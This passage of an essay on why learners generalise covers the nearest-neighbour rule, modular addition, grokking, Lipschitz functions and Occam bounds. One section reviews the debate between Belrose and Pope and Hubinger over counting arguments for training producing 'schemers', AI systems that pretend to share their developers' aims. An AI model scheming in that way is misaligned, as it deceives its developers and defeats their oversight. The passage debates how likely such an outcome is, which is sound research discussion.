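The 1-NN rule also beats chance on some simple functions. For example, if the label is the first of the seven bits and the rule stores 64 random strings, an unseen string almost always has a stored neighbour that differs in one bit. That bit is equally likely to be any of the seven, so with random tie-breaking the rule is wrong on about 1/7 of unseen strings, or 14%. It succeeds because changing one bit usually leaves the label unchanged. Good results on such functions alone therefore don't show whether a learner is biased towards short descriptions or towards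 similar outputs on similar inputs. The direct measurements on random networks are stronger evidence of a bias towards short descriptions, though only for small networks and this measure of complexity.

Another question is whether such preferences come from gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used other methods to fit networks to the training data. One was guess-and-check, and another changed the weights step by step, keeping changes that improved the fit. With very small training sets, these networks classified new images about as well as those trained by gradient descent. But in the more recent estimates by Pakman and colleagues, which covered larger training sets, random networks did clearly worse than trained ones. Networks can therefore generalise to some extent without gradient descent, but it seems to contribute more than the 2023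 results suggested.

### Addition modulo a prime

Neural networks and the 1-NN rule give almost completely different results on modular addition. The input is a pair of whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112, and the label is the remainder of a + b after division by 113. For example, 100 and 20 have the label 7. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs. In a one-hot encoding, each number is a list of 113 digits with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, so any two different numbers are the same distance apart.

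Suppose the learner has stored a random 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and has to label the unseen pair (a, b). A stored pair that shares one number with it is at distance √2, and one that shares neither is at distance 2. The nearest neighbour therefore shares one number with (a, b) if any such pair is stored. There are 224 such pairs, and the chance that none is stored is about 0.7²²⁴, or 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

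But a pair that shares exactly one number always has a different label, because a + b′ and a + b have different remainders whenever b′ differs from b. The 1-NN rule is therefore wrong on essentially every unseen pair, while random guessing would be right on one in 113. Taking a vote among the nearest stored pairs doesn't help, because none of the roughly 67 at distance √2 has the right label. As with parity, the 1-NN error goes to zero only because the sample eventually contains nearly every pair.

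In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 30% of the pairs in this task. It fitted these pairs within about 1,400 passes through the data. Its error on the other 70% fell sharply only after about 10,000 passes, but it eventually reached near-perfect accuracy on them. This delay is called grokking, a name Alethea Power and colleagues introduced in 2022 for similar results with addition and other operations modulo 97.

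Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network represents each number as angles on circles and combines the angles so that the result depends on a + b. Pairs with the same sum then have similar internal representations. A nearest-neighbour rule that measured distance between those representations should do well, but only because training had already produced the relevant distance. A distance that ignored the order of the two numbers would help much less. It would classify an unseen pair (a, b) correctly when (b, a) was in the sample, which happens about 30% of the time.

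The result doesn't show that the architecture alone favours the short rule, because training included weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Without regularisation, the networks in this setup fitted the training pairs but didn't generalise. The same network, trained on the same data, was also an interpolating classifier with poor accuracy on unseen pairs for thousands of passes.

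### Tasks where the usual bias hurts

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, asked whether standard networks' bias toward simple functions suits every task. They searched for new activation functions that improved performance on each task and compared the resulting networks with ReLU networks. For image classification, the best activation functions they found were nearly the same as ReLU and its common variants. For tabular data, regression and grokking tasks, other activation functions did better and made the networks favour more complex functions. The same was true of tasks whose training data contain a misleading shortcut, such as a background that usually appears with one class. A bias toward simple functions can make a network learn the shortcut instead of the intended feature.

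Modular addition shows why the measure of simplicity matters. The rule has a very short description, but its output changes whenever a or b changes by one. A network biased toward functions that vary slowly may therefore have difficulty learning it, even though a learner biased toward short descriptions would favour it.

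## Whether the rule shows that generalisation needs no simplicity bias

Explanations of why neural networks generalise often appeal to a preference for simple functions. For example, Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, concludes that networks must have an inductive bias toward functions of low complexity, because they can also express many functions that fit the data and generalise badly. The 1-NN rule suggests that learners in general have no such need. The argument has two premises:

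- When the input determines the label, the rule's expected error goes to zero as the sample grows.
- The rule stores a list of examples that grows with the sample, and it never looks for a shorter description of them.

The conclusion is that generalisation does not require a bias toward simple functions.

The rule does store every example, but the classifier it produces may still have a short description. In the threshold example, the whole classifier can be described by one number, the position of the learned boundary, however many examples the rule has stored. For the disc in the square, each stored example has a region of points closer to it than to any other example. The example affects the learned boundary only if its region touches that of an example with the other label. At n = 10,000, only a few hundred examples affect the boundary. These classifiers have short descriptions because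 the true labels do, and the rule itself does not favour short descriptions. If the labels were coin flips, nearly every stored example would affect the boundary.

The 1-NN rule therefore reaches zero error in the limit on every realisable distribution in d-dimensional space, without comparing functions by length. This refutes the claim that every learner needs a preference for shorter functions to generalise. It doesn't settle whether neural networks have this preference, or whether it helps them at realistic sample sizes. It also doesn't show that a learner can do without any inductive bias, since the 1-NN rule relies on its distance function.

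### The least steep function that fits

One reply is that the 1-NN rule does prefer simple functions, if "simple" means smooth. Von Luxburg and Bousquet made this idea precise in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (2004). The labels are −1 and +1, and a classifier outputs the sign of a real-valued function f. The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest ratio of |f(x) − f(y)| to the distance between x and y, so it measures how steep f can get. The task is to find a function that equals the label at every stored example and has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant.

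Let D be the smallest distance between two stored examples with different labels. Any function that fits the labels changes by 2 over this distance, so its constant is at least L = 2/D. Two functions that reach this minimum are the upper and lower Lipschitz extensions:

U(x) = the minimum over all i of yᵢ + L × (distance from x to xᵢ)

V(x) = the maximum over all i of yᵢ − L × (distance from x to xᵢ)

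At a stored example xⱼ, the term of U with i = j is yⱼ. No other term is smaller, because L times the distance between two examples is at least the difference between their labels. So U fits every label. Each term has steepness L, and taking their minimum can't increase it. The same reasoning applies to V, and every other function that fits the labels with constant L lies between V and U.

Now let F be the average of U and V. Write a for the distance from x to the nearest example labelled +1, and b for the distance to the nearest one labelled −1. Then

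U(x) = min(1 + La, Lb − 1) and V(x) = max(1 − La, −1 − Lb).

If a is smaller than b, the maximum in V is 1 − La. Adding this to U and halving gives

F(x) = ½ min(2, L(b − a)) = min(1, (b − a)/D),

which is positive. If b is smaller than a, the same steps give −min(1, (a − b)/D), which is negative. The sign of F is therefore the label of the nearest example. In other words, the 1-NN classifier is the sign of a function that fits all the labels and is as flat as any such function can be.

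This does distinguish the 1-NN rule from the lookup table. Von Luxburg and Bousquet show that a function with Lipschitz constant L keeps its boundary at least 1/L, or D/2, away from every stored example. The lookup table has no such margin, because it outputs 0 at inputs right next to examples with label 1. The same minimisation produces the support vector machine if the learner may use only linear functions.

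But flatness alone does not explain why the 1-NN error goes to zero, because U and V are exactly as flat as F. U is positive everywhere except within D/2 of an example labelled −1. For the disc in the square, where inputs outside the disc now have label −1, the closest pair of opposite examples is typically about n^(−2/3) apart. At n = 10,000 this distance is about 0.002, so U is negative on only about 3% of the square. A classifier that uses the sign of U outputs +1 everywhere else, and its error is about 78%, rising towards 80% as n grows. The 1-NN error at n = 10,000 is 0.5%. The 1-NN rule has a low error because it uses the midpoint between U and V, whose sign matches the label of the nearest example.

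The rule also makes the function as steep as the labels require. If the classes touch, D goes to zero as the sample grows, and L grows without limit. The modified rule of Kontorovich and Weiss is more clearly biased towards flat functions, because it gives up some fit to the training labels to keep opposite labels apart.

### Which measure of simplicity

Whether smoothness counts as simplicity depends on how simplicity is measured. A commenter on Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) points out that smoothness and short description length don't always go together. A random walk changes little from one step to the next, but describing it means listing every step. A tall square wave jumps abruptly, but a few words describe it. Parity also has a short rule but isn't smooth, since flipping any one bit changes its value.

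The 1-NN rule shows that generalisation does not need a preference for short descriptions. It is much weaker evidence that generalisation can occur without a preference for similar outputs on similar inputs, because the rule has that preference.

Description length also depends on the language used. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that, for any finite set of hypotheses, some universal language puts their lengths in any chosen order. The usual defence is that translating between two such languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, so enough data outweighs the choice of language. Muhlstein replies that this number can be large enough to outweigh any given finite sample.

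One could choose a description language that gives the shortest codes to the classifiers 1-NN produces on a particular collection of samples. The rule would then have a simplicity bias on those samples, but so would any other learner if the language were chosen to suit it. The claim that generalisation needs a simplicity bias is therefore trivial unless the language is fixed before one looks at what the learner does.

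### What the limit leaves out

Skalse gives a different reply, accepting that the 1-NN rule has no preference for short descriptions but arguing that its success is unsurprising with unlimited data. Skalse argues that generalisation is puzzling only when the training data are few relative to what the learner can express. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points has about 450,000 degrees of freedom left, so we should expect it to predict poorly. Yet a neural network with 500,000 parameters generalises well from 50,000 images of digits. With infinite data, Skalse says, classical theory already explains why any sufficiently well-behaved learner does well.

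A variant of the threshold example supports this reply. Suppose we cut the interval from 0 to 1 into 1,000 equal pieces, shuffle them randomly, and measure the distance between inputs by their new positions. The 1-NN rule then favours functions that look erratic in the original order, but its error still goes to zero for every realisable distribution, because the shuffled inputs also lie on a line.

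However, with the shuffled distance the true label switches about 500 times instead of once, and each switch adds about 1/(2n) to the error once every piece between switches holds many examples. At n = 100,000, the error is 0.25% with the shuffled distance and 0.0005% with the ordinary one. Both biases lead to the same limit, but the shuffled distance needs about 500 times as much data to reach the same error, so a proof about the limit can't show which bias is useful in practice.

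Still, some biases are worse than others even with unlimited data. The lookup table's error on the threshold example stays at 50%. Skalse compares the amount of data with expressive power. The 1-NN rule can fit any labels on any number of distinct inputs, so its data are always few by that comparison, yet its error goes to zero. The relevant comparison for this rule is between the amount of data and how intricate the true labels are under the chosen distance, for example how often they switch.

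Hubinger argues that inductive biases will continue to matter as machine learning uses more data. A Bayesian learner's prior, which gives some hypotheses more weight than others, loses influence as evidence accumulates, but networks grow along with their datasets. In a pattern called double descent, the error on new inputs first falls as networks get larger, then rises around the size where they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. The networks beyond that size all fit the training data perfectly, so Hubinger attributes their further improvement to inductive bias.

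One commenter on the post reconciles the two views by arguing that more data weakens the influence of a fixed-size network's bias, while enlarging the network without adding data strengthens it. Another objects that double descent disappears if training stops when accuracy on held-out data stops improving, which is common practice.

Hubinger also infers that the larger networks find simpler functions. The argument uses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations: if two hypotheses fit equally well, the one that generalises better must be the simpler one. This inference assumes Occam's razor, so the better performance of large networks can't also be evidence for the principle.

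### A labelling drawn at random

The most general reply is that a learner needs some bias, whether or not that bias favours simplicity. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs and the learner chooses uniformly among all labellings that fit its sample. For any input outside the sample, half of these labellings give label 1 and half give label 0, so the learner does no better than chance there. Its error falls only as the sample covers more of the inputs.

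Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use this kind of count to parody an argument that training will produce "schemers", AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims. According to that argument, a schemer is the more likely result because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Belrose and Pope answer that, by the same logic, training should produce networks that overfit, since many more functions overfit than generalise.

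Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from problems to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of them fit the training problems. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these with more than 50% accuracy on the other problems was too small for standard software to compute. A simple bound puts it below one in 10^184,000,000, yet the trained network did generalise.

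The network can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but were right on less than 53% of new inputs (guessing would give 50%). Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like drawing uniformly from the functions that fit, and that counting arguments of this kind are unsound.

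In a comment on the essay, Hubinger accepts that counting functions wrongly predicts overfitting, but says we should count programs or parameter settings instead. Suppose a general rule takes 100 bits to write as a program, while a memorising program takes 200 bits to memorise the data and another 50 to determine its answers on unseen inputs. Counted as functions, the memorising solutions outnumber the rule by 2⁵⁰ to one. But if the program is a random string of 250 bits, the rule is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as all the memorising programs together, for the same reason that shorter programs were more likely in Buzaglo and colleagues' example.

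Belrose replied that this is no longer indifference between possibilities, because the set-up gives exponentially more weight to short programs. Belrose also saw no reason why conclusions about such programs should carry over to neural networks. Hubinger would accept counting a network's actual parameter settings, but thinks nobody understands them well enough yet. The theorems about networks with random weights provide such a count for some architectures, but they don't show how closely gradient descent resembles a random draw.

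The two sides therefore agree that training is not equally likely to produce every function. They disagree about whether counting something else, such as programs or weight settings, predicts which function it produces. The 1-NN rule's bias comes from neither programs nor weights, so counting them is not the only way to explain generalisation. But having a bias isn't enough to generalise, because on parity the rule is wrong on nearly every unseen string, which is worse than choosing a function uniformly at random.

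Belrose and Pope also parody arguments from simplicity. A network that overfits could output a constant on everything outside its training set, which sounds simpler than a rule that gives varied answers. The lookup table does this, but its description has to include the exceptions to the constant. In the threshold example with n = 100, it has to list about 50 examples with label 1, while the true function needs one number. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming their essay criticises, similarly objects that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function doesn't seem simple.

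### Simple data and simple learners

A learner that does not look for short descriptions may still succeed only where they exist. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) study this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They prove that when labels are uniformly random, almost certainly no classifier that is small relative to the dataset predicts them noticeably better than chance.

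The proof uses compression. Suppose a classifier with a program of 1,000 bits predicted 90% of 10,000 coin flips correctly. Recording which predictions were wrong would take about 4,700 bits, so the program and the corrections together would describe all the labels in fewer than 6,000 bits. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible label sequences and fewer than 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ descriptions that short, so at most one sequence in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ has such a short description. The 1-NN rule can fit all 10,000 coin flips without contradicting this theorem, because its description includes every label.

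Successful 1-NN classification also implies that the labels are compressible. Suppose we go through 10,000 examples from the threshold problem in order, predict each label with 1-NN from the earlier examples, and record only the positions of the mistakes. There will be about five mistakes, and each position takes about 14 bits, so the 10,000 one-bit labels can be recovered from the inputs and about 70 bits. More generally, if the 1-NN error goes to zero as the number of examples grows, so do the expected share of mistakes and the number of bits needed per label. The labels then have a short description relative to their number, but the learner did not need a preference for short descriptions to predict them.

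Goldblum and colleagues argue that real datasets tend to have low complexity and that neural networks are biased towards low complexity too. They rearranged tables of data, about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, into the shape of images and gave them to convolutional networks. The networks could still compress the labels, although the data had no visual structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was exponentially more likely to generate number sequences with short formulas than sequences with long ones, and even language models with random weights favoured simpler sequences. They conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can handle many kinds of problem, from small samples to large ones.

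Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, which makes some functions less favoured without ruling them out as a hard bias would. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalised 512 times as much as an equally large one on x. The polynomial then fits a straight line to points that lie on one, but it can still bend if fitting the data requires it. In Wilson's comparison on three problems of different complexity, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than plain polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 at every sample size.

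Wilson uses a standard bound to explain why this works. If a classifier has a description of K bits in a code chosen before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ error on the training data + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The code must also have no complete description that is the beginning of another. A large network can have a small K if its weights compress well. Wilson cites a bound of this general kind under which a network with millions of parameters has a CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

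The 1-NN rule's stored labels alone take n bits if we write them out. The square-root term in the description-length bound is then at least √(ln 2 / 2), or about 59%, at every sample size, which is worse than guessing between two classes. Yet the rule's error goes to zero on realisable data as n grows. So a short description is not the only way to guarantee a low error.

This is compatible with Wilson's most general statement, that good generalisation requires "a prior bias towards certain types of solutions", because the 1-NN rule's distance measure gives it such a bias. Wilson also says that a flexible set of functions, a demand to fit the data and a simplicity bias are enough to reproduce benign overfitting. They may be, but they aren't the only combination that works. The weighted-neighbour rule of Belkin and colleagues also fits every noisy label and approaches the Bayes error, by averaging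 the labels of nearby points.

### Whether learning theory justifies Occam's razor

Philosophers dispute whether results like these give a reason to believe simpler hypotheses, and the dispute starts from a short calculation. Suppose a learner chooses from C functions, all fixed before it sees any data. As in the guarantee for random networks, each function with an error of at least ε fits n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance that any of them fits is at most C(1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 functions and 1,150 examples, there is at most a 1% chance that a function with an error of 1% or more fits them all.

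In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues used this reasoning to analyse "Occam algorithms", which find a function that fits the data and has a description much shorter than the data. Fewer than 2ˡ⁺¹ descriptions have at most l bits, which limits C, so the chosen function probably generalises. Many computer scientists took this as support for Occam's razor.

But the calculation depends only on the number of functions. Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proves a very similar theorem for a learner that favours complex hypotheses, and argues that, read in the same way, it would justify an "Anti-Occam's razor". Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* gives an example in which all possible programs are numbered and the learner can use only those whose number is a prime no larger than n. At n = 10,000 there are 1,229 of them, and the chance that any with an error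 of 0.2% or more fits all the data is below three in a million. As n grows, most of the allowed programs have enormous numbers and so must be long and complicated, but the argument still works because there are few of them, and it would work just as well for a random set of the same size.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann's anti-Occam learner is not well defined, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long, so there may be no most complex hypotheses. They also point out that the calculation is useful only if the chosen set contains a function that fits. A learner that starts with short descriptions and keeps raising the limit will eventually include the true function, if that function has a finite description. A learner that picks a thousand programs at random would need some other reason to expect the true function to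 be among them.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis still agree with Herrmann that none of this makes a simpler hypothesis more likely to be true. They quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". They regard simplicity as a practical way to organise a search when one knows little about the answer.

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a qualified justification for preferring simplicity, in which simplicity is a property of a class of functions, not of a single function. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If it is finite, a learner can find nearly the best function in the class from an amount of data calculable in advance. The justification is relative to the choice of class, since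 the theory doesn't show that the class contains a good function.

This kind of simplicity has little to do with how short a formula is. The functions that output 1 when sin(bx) is positive and 0 otherwise are each specified by a single number b. Yet however we label any finite number of the inputs 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, some value of b produces those labels. The class therefore has infinite VC dimension, although its formula is shorter than those of many classes with finite VC dimension.

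Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni did much to bring these ideas into philosophy with their 2007 book *Reliable Reasoning*, which applies learning theory to the problem of induction (Harman and Kulkarni 2009, *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*). In their replies to critics, they point out that a nearest-neighbour model defines a function from an input's features to a class, just as a trained neural network does. This addresses a possible objection that the 1-NN rule is not a counterexample because it only compares cases and never adopts a general hypothesis that could be simple or complex.

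Sterkenburg's justification does not extend to the 1-NN rule, because the rule can produce any labelling of any finite set of inputs, so the class of classifiers it can produce has infinite VC dimension. In the example with 1,000 functions, 1,150 examples are enough for any distribution of inputs, provided the true function is one of the thousand. The 1-NN rule needs no such assumption about the true function, but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need.
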